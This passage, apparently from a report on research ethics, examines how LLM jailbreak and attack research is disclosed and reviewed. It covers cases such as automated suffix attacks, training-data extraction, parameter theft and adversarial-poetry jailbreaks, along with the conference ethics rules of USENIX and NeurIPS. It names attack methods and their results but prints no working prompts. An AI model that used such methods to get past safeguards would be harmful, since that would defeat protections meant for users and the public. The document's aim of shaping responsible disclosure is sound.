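Zou and colleagues wrote that they were disclosing their research "in full", but Metz (2023) reported in the *New York Times* that they had withheld some of their jailbreaks to limit misuse, and had told the companies about the method earlier the same week. As with *REPRO*, withholding them can't have achieved much, because readers could use the published code to generate a virtually unlimited number of new ones. A few days was enough for the companies to block particular prompts, and the researchers knew of no complete fix that a longer embargo would have allowed.

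Their decision depended on the harm being small, which it probably was in July 2023. Matt Fredrikson, a member of the team, said in Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers Discover New Vulnerability in Large Language Models* that the direct harm from a chatbot's objectionable output might not be especially severe at the time. He was more worried about future systems that act without supervision. The team expected the danger to grow, yet released a tool that would still be available when it did. In August 2024 the project's code page, *LLM Attacks*, announced a faster and easier version. A team that justifies publication by today's low stakes should also consider what its code could do to models three years from now.

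Nasr and colleagues took almost three weeks to understand their discovery. One of them noticed ChatGPT behaving strangely on 11 July 2023, while working on something else. On 31 July the team found that the output matched text in a public dataset, and on 30 August it sent OpenAI a draft of the paper. In early August, several outsiders had come across the same exploit without realising that the model was repeating training data. Attackers could have rediscovered the trick within a month and still not known that it extracted training data until they read the paper. A team that expects rediscovery should ask whether others would find the whole result or only the less useful part of it.

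The 90-day embargo led to only a partial fix. After publication, 404 Media's *Google Researchers' Attack Convinces ChatGPT to Reveal Its Training Data* described a failed attempt to repeat the attack. But a reporter still got a result from the model through Microsoft's cloud service, according to The Decoder's *Research team exploits ChatGPT vulnerability to extract training data*. Researchers should therefore also check any other companies' services that offer the model before ending an embargo.

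Carlini and colleagues were the most careful of the three. They got OpenAI's approval before extracting the parameters of its models and worked with the company to confirm the result. They also warned popular services that were not vulnerable to their attack, in case a variant worked on them. In their abstract, they give the internal dimensions of two of OpenAI's smaller models, but for GPT-3.5 Turbo they say only that they recovered the figure. They note in their impact statement that other researchers had found the weakness at about the same time.

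They also had the easiest decision, because the attack threatened companies' trade secrets rather than the public, and the two main targets had already changed their services. Publishing the full method was reasonable here, but it is a poor precedent for a jailbreak that endangers the public and that no single company can fix.

*Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2025) is the more recent and harder case. It tested 25 closed and open-weight models. Its hand-written prompts succeeded 62% of the time on average, and more than 90% against some developers' models.

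Most attack papers can name the class of an attack without explaining how to carry it out. This paper's title gives away the central idea, which people can try without writing code. Withholding the prompts from such a paper prevents copying, but people can still write their own. Even a warning about the attack would therefore help nearly as many attackers as publishing the method.

The paper could have said that certain changes of style defeat safeguards and disclosed the particular style only to developers. That would have attracted less attention, but attackers would have had to do some searching to find the style. Instead, the paper named it, and other researchers were extending the idea within weeks. *Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs* (2025) applied it to Portuguese the following month. This is evidence of how fast readers can build on a simple attack,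 though not that criminals did so.

### The claim that an attack is already public

Authors often defend a release by pointing out that attackers already have something similar. Zou and colleagues did so in 2023, and *ADVERSA* is a more recent example.

The claim that an attack is already public is often true of the weakness it exploits but less true of the tool that carries it out. Harry Owiredu-Ashley, the independent researcher who wrote *ADVERSA*, withheld his prompts but announced the release of the model that writes them. He built the model because GPT-4 had refused about 85% of his requests to generate attacks in preliminary tests. It removed most of that difficulty for him, and would do the same for anyone who downloaded it. The model succeeded in only 4 of 15 conversations in the experiment, so the added danger may be modest. But releasing a new tool for an attack isn't justified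 just because that class of attack was already public.

The larger problem is that the argument covers only one release at a time. Suppose, with invented figures, that 50 papers each cut the remaining cost of an attack by 5%. Each team could truthfully call its contribution small, but together the papers would reduce the cost of a $10,000 attack to about $770.

New attacks sometimes build on published material. The attacker model in *ADVERSA* learned partly from three public collections of harmful requests, including one from Zou and colleagues, so material released in 2023 helped train an attack tool in 2026. Similarly, FAR.AI combined simple public techniques, none of which needed to be dangerous on its own, into universal jailbreaks of two leading models.

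Defenders also build on published work. Fredrikson said that many proposed defences for older kinds of AI build directly on published attacks, and the public collections that trained the *ADVERSA* attacker also let researchers compare models on the same test. The cumulative effect is a reason to be careful about additions that mainly save attackers work, such as packaged code and ready-made prompts, but not a reason to stop publishing. A team relying on the "already public" argument should be able to name the public source and say what the new release would let an attacker do that the old one didn't. A paper that gives attackers nothing new may not be worth much to defenders either.

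### What withholding costs

Other researchers can't reproduce a result without the materials. They may be unable to tell a real weakness from a grading error, or find out whether a later model has the same problem. A company that was never told about the attack can't check its own product. Developers can test a defence only against attacks they can run, so it may look strong just because nobody outside one laboratory has the attack that defeats it.

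Releasing the method can avoid much of this problem. More than two years after Carlini and colleagues published their theft of model parameters, *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) proposed a defence against it. The defence targets a specific step of the attack, so a vague warning would hardly have been enough to design it. Designing it did not require the parameters that Carlini and colleagues had extracted and deleted.

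The usual compromise is to share materials on request. *ADVERSA* offers its full materials to researchers who want to replicate the work, and summaries of two withheld test objectives to "verified AI safety researchers". Its ethics section doesn't explain how the author, an independent researcher working alone, would verify them. Partnership on AI warns that vetting is difficult and restrictions on use are hard to enforce. A university or a shared institution could check applicants more reliably than an author working alone, but authors would need to find one willing to do it.

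A team can also release material in stages. Partnership on AI's suggestions include announcing a release date in advance, reviewing the decision at set intervals, or waiting for an event such as another group coming close to publishing the same result. The last option suits an attack that others may rediscover, because the team withholds the code only while secrecy protects someone.

Researchers who delay publishing an attack risk losing credit for it. To prevent this, Partnership on AI proposes publishing a cryptographic hash of the paper, a short string calculated from the file. When the team later releases the file, anyone can repeat the calculation and confirm that the text existed when the hash was published. Alternatively, a journal could hold the paper and vouch for the date. A doctoral student can't easily use a paper that employers can't read in a job application, so the same proposal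 suggests a log of accepted but delayed papers to show them.

Partial release can also fail because the team misjudges which part is dangerous. Partnership on AI describes a hypothetical organisation that publishes what it considers the safe portion of its work, from which a student reconstructs the rest. In another of its hypothetical cases, a company claims to be withholding work to protect the public when it is protecting its intellectual property. A team that withholds something should therefore say what and why, so that outsiders can at least question the decision.

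### Papers that teach defenders little

The reasoning so far applies only if an attack paper has something to teach. *Do not write that jailbreak paper* (2025), the ICLR blog post criticizing marginal gains, compares most new jailbreak papers to entries in ImageNet, the image-recognition contest in which teams competed for slightly higher scores. Many of these papers present new versions of the old trick of wrapping a harmful request in fiction.

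Security research offers a better example. After a famous paper explained buffer overflows, in which an attacker makes a program write past the end of its allotted memory, the important later work found fundamentally new ways to exploit the weakness or defend against it. Academics did not publish hundreds of papers that each showed another buffer overflow. The blog post also points out that researchers still test models with the original automated jailbreak from Zou and colleagues rather than its slightly improved successors. It is hard to argue that defenders needed the successors if they don't use them.

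This lowers P, the benefit of publishing. If a minor variation prevented 5 incidents instead of 80, and 60 attackers could still use it, publishing the method would be worthwhile only if about 92% of them would have found it anyway. In practice A would usually fall too, because someone whose attack works 60% of the time can try again instead of looking for one that works 65% of the time, so most such papers are probably closer to useless than to dangerous.

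When a paper has little to teach, withholding its code and prompts barely hurts defenders, so even a small risk justifies it. A minor variation is worth more if it defeats a defence that people trust, because they can then stop relying on that defence. The blog post itself describes jailbreaks as tools for evaluating safeguards and sets a high standard for proposed defences, which people can't meet without strong attacks to test against.

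### The Partnership on AI's six recommendations

The most organised attempt to turn these arguments into habits was Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), a white paper on AI research in general. It makes six recommendations:

1. Researchers should report more in their papers, including the size of the contribution, its likely consequences and the computing power it took.
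2. Researchers should make discussion of consequences a normal part of their work.
3. Research leaders should review consequences early, while a team can still change the project.
4. Research leaders should praise people who identify possible harms.
5. Conferences and journals should judge how seriously authors have considered the consequences.
6. Conferences and journals should set up a separate review, with a wider range of experts, for papers that may be too risky to publish as they stand.

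In an attack paper, reporting the computing power also indicates how many people could afford the attack. In its sixth recommendation, the most relevant here, Partnership on AI singles out papers that demonstrate attacks, whose authors have to warn people without making it easy for malicious users to act. It suggests redacting parts of the paper, releasing it in stages, or giving the code only to vetted people. It also asks reviewers not to base their decision only on the risks that authors admit to, because authors would then learn to admit to fewer.

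Conferences have since moved toward the last two recommendations, but the white paper's influence is hard to judge. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had already required broader-impact statements in 2020, and IEEE S&P set up its ethics committee after the Minnesota affair. The effect of the recommendations for research leaders is harder to trace, because companies rarely publish details of their internal reviews. Partnership on AI also suggested a pool of experts to advise on difficult publication decisions, but its project page describes this only as an idea. In a job notice, *Publication Norms Research Fellow*, the organisation sought someone to study the challenges of adopting responsible publication practices, so it evidently did not think recommendations were enough.

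Partnership on AI warned that its advice could, among other problems, waste researchers' time, give them a false sense of security, or hand attackers a list of ideas. It also acknowledged that advising authors to discuss consequences in proportion to the size of their contribution might tempt them to understate that contribution. This worry fits attack papers especially well, because researchers have a reason to emphasize a method's novelty when they describe the science and play it down when they describe the risk. On a single web page, Zou and colleagues contrasted their automated attack with traditional jailbreaks and justified releasing it on the grounds that similar techniques had already appeared. Both statements can be true, since a new combination of old techniques may be a real advance. But if the attack succeeds because of that combination, publishing it gives attackers something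 they did not have before, so a reviewer should read the passages on novelty and risk side by side.

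## Ethics review at security conferences

For most attack studies, nobody outside the team judges the ethics until the authors submit a paper. Security researchers publish their main results at conferences, and the four leading ones are USENIX Security, IEEE S&P, NDSS and ACM CCS. At each, a programme committee of fellow researchers reviews submissions, and its chairs make the final decisions.

### From submission to decision

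Suppose the team with the invented jailbreak had submitted its paper to USENIX Security 2026. At registration, USENIX asked authors to attest that they had read its ethics rules, that they had considered the ethics of the study and believed their conduct and future plans were ethical, and that the paper had an ethics section following the guidelines. Each author also had to confirm the submission terms from a personal account, so the supervisor could not sign for the two students. Attesting makes it hard for authors to claim later that they did not know the rules, but it gives reviewers no evidence that they followed them.

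The ethics section provides some of that evidence. The team had one page to explain whom it had warned, how it had limited its queries and why it was withholding its prompts, which is little space for a study with nine kinds of stakeholder. Reviewers could judge the reasoning but not check most of the facts. IEEE S&P accepted the Hypocrite Commits paper after a review in which the paper gave a misleading account of its experiment.

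Reviewers read a paper mainly for its technical merit and flag it if they notice an ethical problem. According to Hantke and colleagues, the research ethics committee then looks only at the flagged papers. Several of their interviewees worried that technically minded reviewers miss ethical problems, and one suggested that the committee also check papers at random. Interviewees much preferred reviewers to explain a concern in writing rather than give it a numerical score.

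One or two members of the ethics committee read each flagged paper and question the authors through the submission website. They might ask the jailbreak team whether all four developers had replied, or how businesses running the open-weight model could protect themselves. A team can still tell a developer about a flaw before it answers the reviewers, but it can't undo mistreatment of participants. The committee can recommend a decision but has no formal power to reject a paper.

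The chairs decide whether to accept the paper, require changes or reject it, and a few have published a disputed paper with a public statement of concern. USENIX abolished major revisions for 2026, which left its chairs less room for compromise. Authors now get at most two weeks of supervised edits after a favourable decision. Under the 2025 guidelines, a team that had failed, without good reason, to notify a developer risked rejection or a request to revise, but the 2026 guidelines mention only rejection.

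Chairs can't stop a rejected team from publishing elsewhere. One of Hantke and colleagues' interviewees had seen one of the four conferences reject a paper on ethical grounds and another accept it. A junior and a senior researcher largely dismissed the concern that rejected papers would move to lesser venues, because they said publishing there has little impact and does nothing for a career. Their argument holds if the aim is to discourage unethical research, but it doesn't address the danger of publishing a working jailbreak, which attackers can use regardless of the venue's prestige.

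### Publishing with a statement of concern

The best-known compromise concerns Encore, a system for measuring internet censorship that Sam Burnett and Nick Feamster presented at the networking conference SIGCOMM in 2015. Participating websites added code that made visitors' browsers try to load material from other sites and report whether they succeeded. This gave the researchers measurements from countries otherwise hard to study. But the visitors had not agreed to take part, and those living under repressive governments might have seemed to be looking for banned material.

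SIGCOMM's committee accepted the paper and put a statement on its first page. The committee wrote that it appreciated the technical contribution but did not endorse the technique or the experiments. In 2021, NDSS also attached a statement to a paper on how websites can track visitors through the small icons that browsers store.

Hantke and colleagues' interviewees disagreed about whether this is a good practice. Some valued the committee's openness about how it reached its decision, and one former chair saw the statement as a warning against doing such work. Critics said it sets a precedent, since authors learn that a committee will forgive a questionable method if the results are interesting enough. The statement is also easy to miss, because the authors' preprint usually circulates without it. Rejecting the paper has a drawback too, because other researchers who never hear of the study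 may repeat the experiment and the harm.

The compromise suits Encore better than most attack papers. Encore's risks came mainly from running the experiment, so publishing the results did little further damage, and a warning might deter imitators. With a jailbreak, publication is usually the more dangerous part, and a committee's disapproval will not deter a criminal who copies the method. Asking the authors to remove the prompts or delay publication makes more sense for such a paper.

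USENIX already lets authors delay publication. It normally publishes papers from its first round of submissions soon after receiving the final files, which were due on 15 January for the 2026 conference. On request, it would hold a paper until the conference opened on 12 August, which gave developers nearly seven more months to prepare.

### USENIX's rules from 2025 to 2027

USENIX Security was the first of the four conferences to mention research ethics in its call for papers, with a single sentence in 2013. It made an ethics section compulsory for 2025, tightened the requirement for 2026 and dropped it for 2027.

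| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics section | Mandatory | Mandatory, as an appendix of up to one page | Strongly encouraged |
| Method of analysis | Authors' choice; they had to read the guidelines but not follow them exactly | Stakeholder analysis, or a justified alternative | Authors' choice; USENIX suggests consulting the 2026 guidelines |
| Open-science section | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
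| Artifacts due | With the final paper | At submission | Within three days of submission |

The 2025 requirement surprised many authors. Hantke and colleagues, citing a message from the chairs, write that over 20% of submissions in the first of that year's two rounds were rejected, mainly because they had no ethics section. Doupé (2025), in *An Analysis of the Peer Review Process in Security*, reports from the chairs' figures that they administratively rejected 350 of the year's 2,385 submissions (14.7%), 245 in the first round and 105 in the second.

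These numbers are compatible with the reported rate. The 245 rejections would exceed 20% of first-round submissions if there were fewer than 1,225 of them, about half the year's total. The second-round rate would then have been about 9% at most. The cause is less certain. Hantke and colleagues single out missing ethics sections, but in the passage Doupé quotes, the chairs say only that the papers did not comply with the submission policies, which also covered matters such as page limits and anonymity.

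These authors broke a submission rule, but the figures don't show that anyone had done unethical research. The drop in the second round probably means more authors had read the instructions. USENIX had also made the instructions more specific by then, requiring a section titled "Ethics considerations" immediately before the references.

For 2026, USENIX began expecting the ethics section to include a stakeholder analysis. To help authors write one, it published two examples from that year's first round, one of them about machine learning.

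USENIX's *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026) for the following year, revised on 7 July, lists the end of the mandatory ethics section as its first change. It gives no explicit reason, but the chairs expect most papers to use established research approaches and need only limited ethical analysis, so authors and reviewers can save their effort for new or substantial risks. Reviewers will still assess the ethics of every submission and can ask authors for more information, and the chairs can still reject a paper on ethical grounds.

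The chairs may have wanted a change because of complaints like those in Hantke and colleagues' interviews, though the interviews do not confirm this. One former chair said that almost everyone they had talked to hated the mandatory section, mainly because of the automatic rejections. Another senior researcher called the 2026 review form too complicated. Six interviewees thought some work, such as cryptographic studies, did not need an in-depth discussion of ethics.

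Dropping the requirement makes sense for a mathematical proof, but it is riskier for attack papers. One interviewee observed that the papers with the worst ethical problems come from authors who don't realise that ethics applies to their work. Those authors are also the most likely to leave out the section if it is voluntary. The chairs distinguish between established approaches and new risks, but an attack paper can involve both. Testing a model with jailbreaks is now an established approach, yet a particular test can still produce a dangerous new result. It is too early to tell how many attack papers omitted the section, because USENIX was not due to send its first acceptances under the new rules until 3 December 2026.

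### What the 2026 rules ask of an attack paper

USENIX requires prompt disclosure because someone else may find the same flaw. While researchers keep quiet, users are exposed to anyone who has already found it, and the developer loses time it could spend on a fix. Authors who delay must show that waiting was better for users or for people in general. The invented team could not delay just to finish its measurements, and it would have to name the developers it had told and report the outcome. If a flaw affects many organisations, USENIX suggests going through a coordinator such as CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency.

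USENIX does not discuss what authors should do when nobody can fix a flaw, so a team with a jailbreak for an open-weight model has to justify its own decision.

Before testing a live service, researchers must analyse the harm they might cause its provider and its other users. They should look for alternatives, even ones that are harder to carry out, and reduce the size of the experiment where they can. USENIX does not accept earlier researchers' use of a similar test as a justification. The hypothetical team did most of its testing on a downloaded model, so it would do well by this standard, but it would still have to describe the remaining risks.

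USENIX relaxed its rule on breaking a service's terms. In 2025 it told authors to discuss their justification in the paper. In 2026 it asked them at least to weigh the risks and conclude that breaking the terms was appropriate, but let them leave out some or all of the details. This is a reasonable concession to researchers without a safe harbour, since it spares them from admitting in print that they broke the terms. However, reviewers may have to take the authors' word that they weighed the risks.

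USENIX reminds authors and reviewers that the right decision is sometimes not to publish, but it does not specify when. If a team later discovers that its research caused unexpected harm, USENIX wants the team to document the harm and say what it has done to remedy it. USENIX considers it unethical for researchers to foresee a harm, go ahead anyway, and then advise others on how to avoid it. For example, a team that posted working prompts for an unfixable jailbreak could not excuse itself by recommending that later teams withhold theirs.

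### Explaining what the authors withhold

USENIX also wants authors to share their artifacts, which can conflict with preventing harm. There is a strong case for sharing in attack papers. If a team reports that its jailbreak works 80% of the time, reviewers who can't see the prompts and outputs have to trust the team's own grading. But attackers would want those files most.

For 2025, USENIX warned that it could reject a paper that broke its policy by withholding artifacts without good reason. It could also bar authors from future rounds in egregious cases, such as failing to share artifacts they had promised.

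In its 2026 call for papers, USENIX accepted the need to keep adversarial methods from attackers "before defenses are deployed" as one reason for withholding material. In that year's separate call for artifacts, it gave the example of zero-day exploits, attacks on flaws the vendor has had no chance to fix. It still expected authors to release everything else. The jailbreak team could therefore withhold its prompts, attack code and the harmful answers, but would need a separate reason to withhold its grading instructions or the program that calculates its success rates.

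For 2027, USENIX describes the exception as "adversarial risk", which suits open-weight models better. The 2026 wording implies that authors will release the material once defences are ready, but defences may never be ready for copies that nobody can patch.

In 2026, USENIX required that any artifacts authors provided at submission remain publicly available as a condition of acceptance. Taken literally, that would have forced the jailbreak team to publish any prompts it had shown the reviewers. USENIX fixed this for 2027 by letting authors submit artifacts for review and list the ones they will not make public. Only the reviewers assigned to the paper may see them, and they must keep them confidential.

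Authors must share their files through anonymous links that do not track who opens them. This protects the reviewers' identities and works well for most attacks, but it may not be safe enough for the most dangerous ones, because the authors could not tell whether a link had leaked. For a universal jailbreak that produces weapons advice, authors should ask the chairs whether redacted prompts and a sample of harmless outputs would be enough.

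In 2027, USENIX still requires an open-science section but no longer requires an ethics section. A team that kept its prompts secret would have to explain why, but a team that released every prompt would not have to explain why that was safe. Reviewers could still ask if one of them noticed the danger. For attack papers, USENIX could correct this by requiring authors to justify in the open-science section both what they release and what they withhold.

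### IEEE S&P, NDSS and CCS

The call for papers for the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy gives authors more time to notify developers. It strongly recommends disclosure before submission but requires it only by the deadline for answering reviewers. In the second round, papers were due on 13 November 2025 and answers to reviewers on 17 February 2026, so a team could have waited 96 days after the submission deadline before notifying the developer. A developer notified on the last permitted day would have had about two months before final papers were due on 17 April. The chairs allow longer delays only in exceptional cases, and reviewers can reject a paper because its authors have not yet disclosed the flaw.

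Every paper at IEEE S&P must have an ethics section, but authors who see no ethical issue can write "None". This keeps the section short for harmless papers and still makes every author consider the question briefly. It doesn't catch problems that authors fail to notice. The conference encourages but does not require authors to share artifacts, so they face less pressure to release an attack than they do at USENIX.

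IEEE S&P also publishes a review summary of up to 500 words with each accepted paper, explaining why the committee accepted it and what concerns remain. The authors can reply under the same word limit. They can also have a concern removed by revising the paper to address it, which isn't possible with a fixed statement like Encore's. The summaries cover scientific weaknesses as well as ethics, so a committee could use one to record its doubts about an attack paper without singling out the authors.

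NDSS first mentioned ethics in its call for papers in 2015. By early 2026, NDSS, IEEE S&P and USENIX each had a research ethics committee. CCS had none and left flagged papers to the chairs of its subject tracks. Track chairs are more likely than a committee to understand the attack, but they may apply different standards.

ACM CCS tells authors in its 2026 paper template that a university board's approval is neither strictly necessary nor always sufficient, and that the conference follows USENIX's 2026 ethics policy. USENIX no longer requires an ethics section, but it still refers its 2027 authors to the 2026 policy.

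### What researchers think of the system

Hantke and colleagues have made the most detailed study of how these rules developed. They analysed the 99 calls for papers, 12 messages from USENIX chairs and 37 review forms. Between April 2025 and January 2026, they also interviewed ten senior researchers who had chaired a committee or track and ten junior researchers, mostly doctoral students.

The goals that interviewees saw in ethics review fall into four sets: preventing harm to the outside world, building shared norms among security researchers, guiding individual authors and reviewers, and protecting the field's reputation. Two interviewees thought the conferences had already achieved what they needed to, and they were the only two who did not mention shared norms or guidance. Someone who mainly wants to prevent harm may be satisfied once conferences can reject bad papers, while someone who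 wants to educate researchers will see much more to do.

The study identified seven problems:

- The conferences are growing quickly, and their reviewers are tired.
- Ethics committees do not reflect the range of countries and specialities that authors come from.
- Many researchers have little education in ethics.
- Authors, especially junior ones, can't see how committees reach decisions and get little feedback.
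- Overly strict rules may provoke a backlash.
- Procedures differ between conferences and change from year to year.
- Committees see a study only after the researchers have finished it.

The last of these is the most serious for attack research, because the team may already have overloaded a live service or posted its jailbreak before it submits the paper. Inconsistent guidelines are also a problem. Half the interviewees complained that even a single conference changes its guidelines every year, and USENIX did have three sets of rules in three years.

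Ethics requirements may already be backfiring. Two junior interviewees said they copied ethics text from other papers or used a language model to write it. One senior researcher compared the risk to that of complicated password rules, which led people to reuse passwords and choose weaker ones. Another thought the problem was temporary and that reviewers could handle it with comments.

Two admissions can't show how common copying is, though people are probably reluctant to mention it in an interview about ethics. Copied text is especially unreliable in an attack paper, because an assurance that the developer has fixed the flaw might be true for a closed model but false for an open-weight one. USENIX warned authors in 2025 and 2026 against assuming that the analysis in a similar paper would apply to their own.

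The mandatory section also had benefits. More than half the interviewees said that ethics sections helped them reflect on their research, and one said they had thought more about ethics for USENIX Security 2025 than for any other conference.

Hantke and colleagues asked the interviewees to rate improvements out of five. Adding outside ethics experts to the committees and writing guidance for particular research methods both averaged 4.60. A single committee for all four conferences scored 4.00, and a badge for papers with an outstanding ethics section scored only 2.45. The scores are probably inflated, because the interviewers asked people to ignore feasibility. USENIX had already tried adding outside experts in 2025, when it paired philosophers with technical members of its ethics committee. Two interviewees mentioned this arrangement, which reportedly worked well. To review a jailbreak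 that yields weapons advice, a committee would also need a biologist or chemist to judge how much the answers would help an attacker.

In their November 2026 paper, Hantke and colleagues recommend keeping ethics sections mandatory, with clearly defined exceptions, four months after USENIX announced that it would make them voluntary. Authors who thought their work was exempt would first answer four short questions about stakeholders, impacts, mitigations and the decision to proceed. This is a better compromise than USENIX's voluntary section, because the questions would take a cryptographer a few minutes and would make someone writing a jailbreak paper think about who might use the result.

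They also propose a steering body for the whole field that would maintain shared rules and advise on difficult studies at the design stage. Three junior interviewees wanted this early advice, but at least four senior ones thought existing ethics committees had no time to give it. An earlier advice service closed because few researchers used it. One reason was that those who most needed help often hadn't thought about ethics beforehand. A new service would therefore probably need reviewers, supervisors or funders to refer people to it.

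## Impact statements and ethics review at machine-learning conferences

The hypothetical team could instead send its paper to a machine-learning conference. The leading general ones are NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, and the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) runs the main conferences on language technology. NeurIPS (2023) counted 13,321 submissions that year, more than five times as many as USENIX Security received in 2025. Most of those papers don't present attacks, and the conferences' ethics rules mainly cover issues such as biased data, privacy and surveillance.

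### The statement NeurIPS required in 2020

In 2020 NeurIPS began requiring authors to include a broader-impact statement covering the ethical aspects of their work and its possible consequences for society, both good and bad. In *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) note that this matched an earlier proposal to make consequences part of peer review. Its proposers wanted authors to be open about possible harms and to think about how to reduce them. The NeurIPS organisers' own goals are less clear.

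The instructions were also confusing. The conference promised in its FAQ that it would not reject a paper solely because of the statement, but warned in its call for papers that it might reject a submission on ethical grounds. Researchers with theoretical papers could write that their work had no foreseeable consequence for society. About 9% of submissions had no statement, and most of the rest had one of around 100 words. Every accepted paper needed a statement in its final version.

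NeurIPS set up an ethics review at the same time. According to the chairs' account, quoted in Computational Complexity's *The Ethics Board* (2021), ordinary reviewers could flag a paper, and a pool of 22 ethics reviewers then assessed the flagged papers that had also received strong technical reviews. They assessed 13 of more than 9,400 submissions. NeurIPS rejected four on ethical grounds and accepted seven on condition that the authors made changes, such as removing a problematic dataset or discussing the risks more clearly. The chairs' account doesn't include the total number of flagged papers.

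The blog's author complained that outsiders couldn't tell what criteria the chairs had used, and that rejecting unethical research can turn into rejecting research whose questions or results people dislike. The complaint is fair, because a team planning an attack study could not have learned from the chairs' account whether any of the four papers described an attack, or what its authors should have done differently.

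### Why a checklist replaced the statement

The requirement for a separate statement lasted one year. In *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist*, program chairs Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021) explained that authors had asked for more guidance on responsible research and more freedom in how they discussed it. The chairs also wanted authors to think about these questions while writing, so they added a checklist to the paper template. It combined questions about harm to society with questions about limitations, reproducibility and research ethics.

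Authors could now discuss harmful consequences anywhere in the paper, but unlike the old statement, this discussion counted towards the page limit. The chairs raised the limit from eight pages to nine and encouraged authors to use the extra page for societal impacts, though authors could still fill it with more results.

The chairs told reviewers to reward authors, not punish them, for admitting possible harms, so a team would have less reason to hide that its jailbreak still worked.

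NeurIPS also expanded its ethics review in 2021, recruiting 105 ethics reviewers and sending them flagged papers whether or not the science looked good enough for acceptance. Bengio, Raji and colleagues (2021) report in *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* that reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions (2.9%). Eight papers received conditional acceptances, and all eventually got in. The chairs rejected another because its authors could not realistically make the necessary changes in time. One common problem, also familiar from security research, was that authors had attacked publicly deployed systems without adequately warning those responsible before publication.

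Flagging papers for ethics review was unreliable. As part of a wider experiment, NeurIPS assigned 882 papers to two independent committees. One committee flagged 23 of them and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. Whether an attack paper got an ethics review probably depended heavily on who read it.

Late in the process, the chairs searched submissions by keyword and found papers that reviewers should have flagged, including some that used withdrawn datasets or generated faces and voices. Bengio and colleagues recommended making such searches systematic. A search for "jailbreak" and a few similar terms would take almost no effort and find most of the relevant attack papers.

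Reviewers flagged 4.37% of submissions in 2022 and 3.77% in 2023. The 2023 ethics chairs saw the drop as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously. It may be partly due to a change in the review form, because 2023 was the first year main-track reviewers had to name a specific concern. In 2022, they had flagged 80 papers without naming one.

### What NeurIPS asks for in 2026

The 2026 checklist has 16 questions. Authors answer yes, no or N/A and add a sentence or two of justification. NeurIPS rejects papers that arrive without the checklist and publishes the final answers with accepted papers. A "no" is not normally a reason for rejection. The questions that bear most directly on the ethics of an attack paper are:

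- **Question 9** asks whether the research conforms "in every respect" with the NeurIPS Code of Ethics. Authors who answer N/A are admitting that they have not reviewed it.
- **Question 10** asks whether the paper discusses positive and negative effects on society. Authors should point out any direct path to harmful use, and can describe mitigations such as restricted access or publishing defences along with attacks.
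- **Question 11** asks about safeguards for releasing data or models that people could easily misuse.

A team can truthfully answer yes to question 10 and still release every prompt, because the question is only whether the paper discusses the harm. Question 11 is more useful, but its examples are language models, image generators and scraped datasets, so authors might not realise that a file of working jailbreaks is also high-risk data.

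Other questions encourage authors to release more. Reviewers will think less of a paper that nobody can reproduce, although NeurIPS accepts restricted access if other researchers can still check the results in some way. The invented team could meet that standard by sharing its full materials with vetted groups. Authors don't have to publish code unless it is central to the contribution, as it arguably is when the contribution is an automated jailbreaking tool.

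The rule is stricter in the conference's Evaluations and Datasets track, which is a natural fit for collections of attacks. If the main contribution is a reusable tool, NeurIPS requires authors to release the code when they submit. It allows restricted access to datasets in rare cases where this is necessary for ethical reasons or the public interest. A set of working jailbreaks should qualify, but the guidelines don't explicitly allow the same for an attack tool.

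The NeurIPS Code of Ethics, adopted in April 2023, prohibits circulating work that "builds upon or facilitates illegal activity". NeurIPS can't mean this literally, because a literal reading could rule out a paper on a jailbreak that helps with fraud, and the conference's own checklist treats publishing defences alongside attacks as a form of mitigation.

Reviewers and area chairs, who oversee the reviewing of a group of papers, can flag possible violations of the Code. In the Evaluations and Datasets track, reviewers should flag a problem only if they feel unable to judge it or suggest a remedy. This saves the specialists' time, but a reviewer who is wrongly confident that a jailbreak is harmless will not ask for help.

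Ethics reviewers volunteer through an online form. For 2026, NeurIPS asked each to review up to five papers, mostly between 6 and 20 July. NeurIPS's *2024 Ethics Reviewers Guidelines* describe the job as deciding whether the flagged concern is valid and whether the authors have done enough to address it. A paper doesn't have to remove the risk completely.

Ethics reviewers advise the main programme committee, which makes the decision. NeurIPS can reject papers on ethical grounds in extreme cases, and can withdraw a paper's published status if a violation is discovered later. But it describes the review as neither disciplinary nor punitive, and it invited authors to revise and resubmit papers it had rejected for gross violations.

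When a paper is accepted, its authors choose whether to publish the paper's ethics reviews. This avoids advertising a dangerous paper, but it means later teams can rarely find out what the reviewers asked for. NeurIPS could publish yearly anonymous summaries of the cases involving attacks.

### The sentence about disclosure

The Code of Ethics has one sentence on reporting attacks. Authors whose paper exposes a security vulnerability "should follow the responsible disclosure procedures of the system owners". This is good advice for an ordinary software flaw, but it is much harder to apply to a jailbreak.

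Authors may not agree that a jailbreak is a security vulnerability. Google and OpenAI have argued that problems with a model's behaviour don't suit the usual reporting programmes, and a team that shares this view could decide that the sentence doesn't apply. The 2021 chairs would probably have disagreed, since they listed undisclosed attacks on deployed systems under security vulnerabilities.

The owner may also have no procedure for jailbreaks. Meta's vulnerability programme, for example, excludes them. On a literal reading, authors could then tell nobody and still answer yes to question 9, because they have no procedure to follow. That would defeat the purpose of the sentence, since a developer without a procedure needs a warning as much as any other. NeurIPS handles a similar gap better elsewhere in the Code, where it lets researchers who work with human participants at an institution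 without a formal ethics process use an equivalent informal one. When a developer has no disclosure procedure, researchers could similarly write to its security staff or go through a coordinator, set a deadline, and describe in the paper what happened.

Some developers' disclosure procedures are too restrictive for a conference to require. If NeurIPS made authors use a programme with the secrecy terms of Anthropic's weapons bounty, it would let the developer veto criticism of its own product. Authors whose jailbreak works on four models might also have to follow four procedures, one of which forbids telling the other developers.

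The sentence doesn't specify when authors should report, and for an open-weight model it is unclear who the system owner is. The developer is the obvious candidate, but every business that runs a copy also owns a system.

NeurIPS could fix most of this by telling authors to warn whoever can reduce the harm before the paper becomes public. Authors would follow the model owner's disclosure procedure if it allowed publication after a fixed period, and a reasonable substitute otherwise.

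### ICML, ICLR and the ACL conferences

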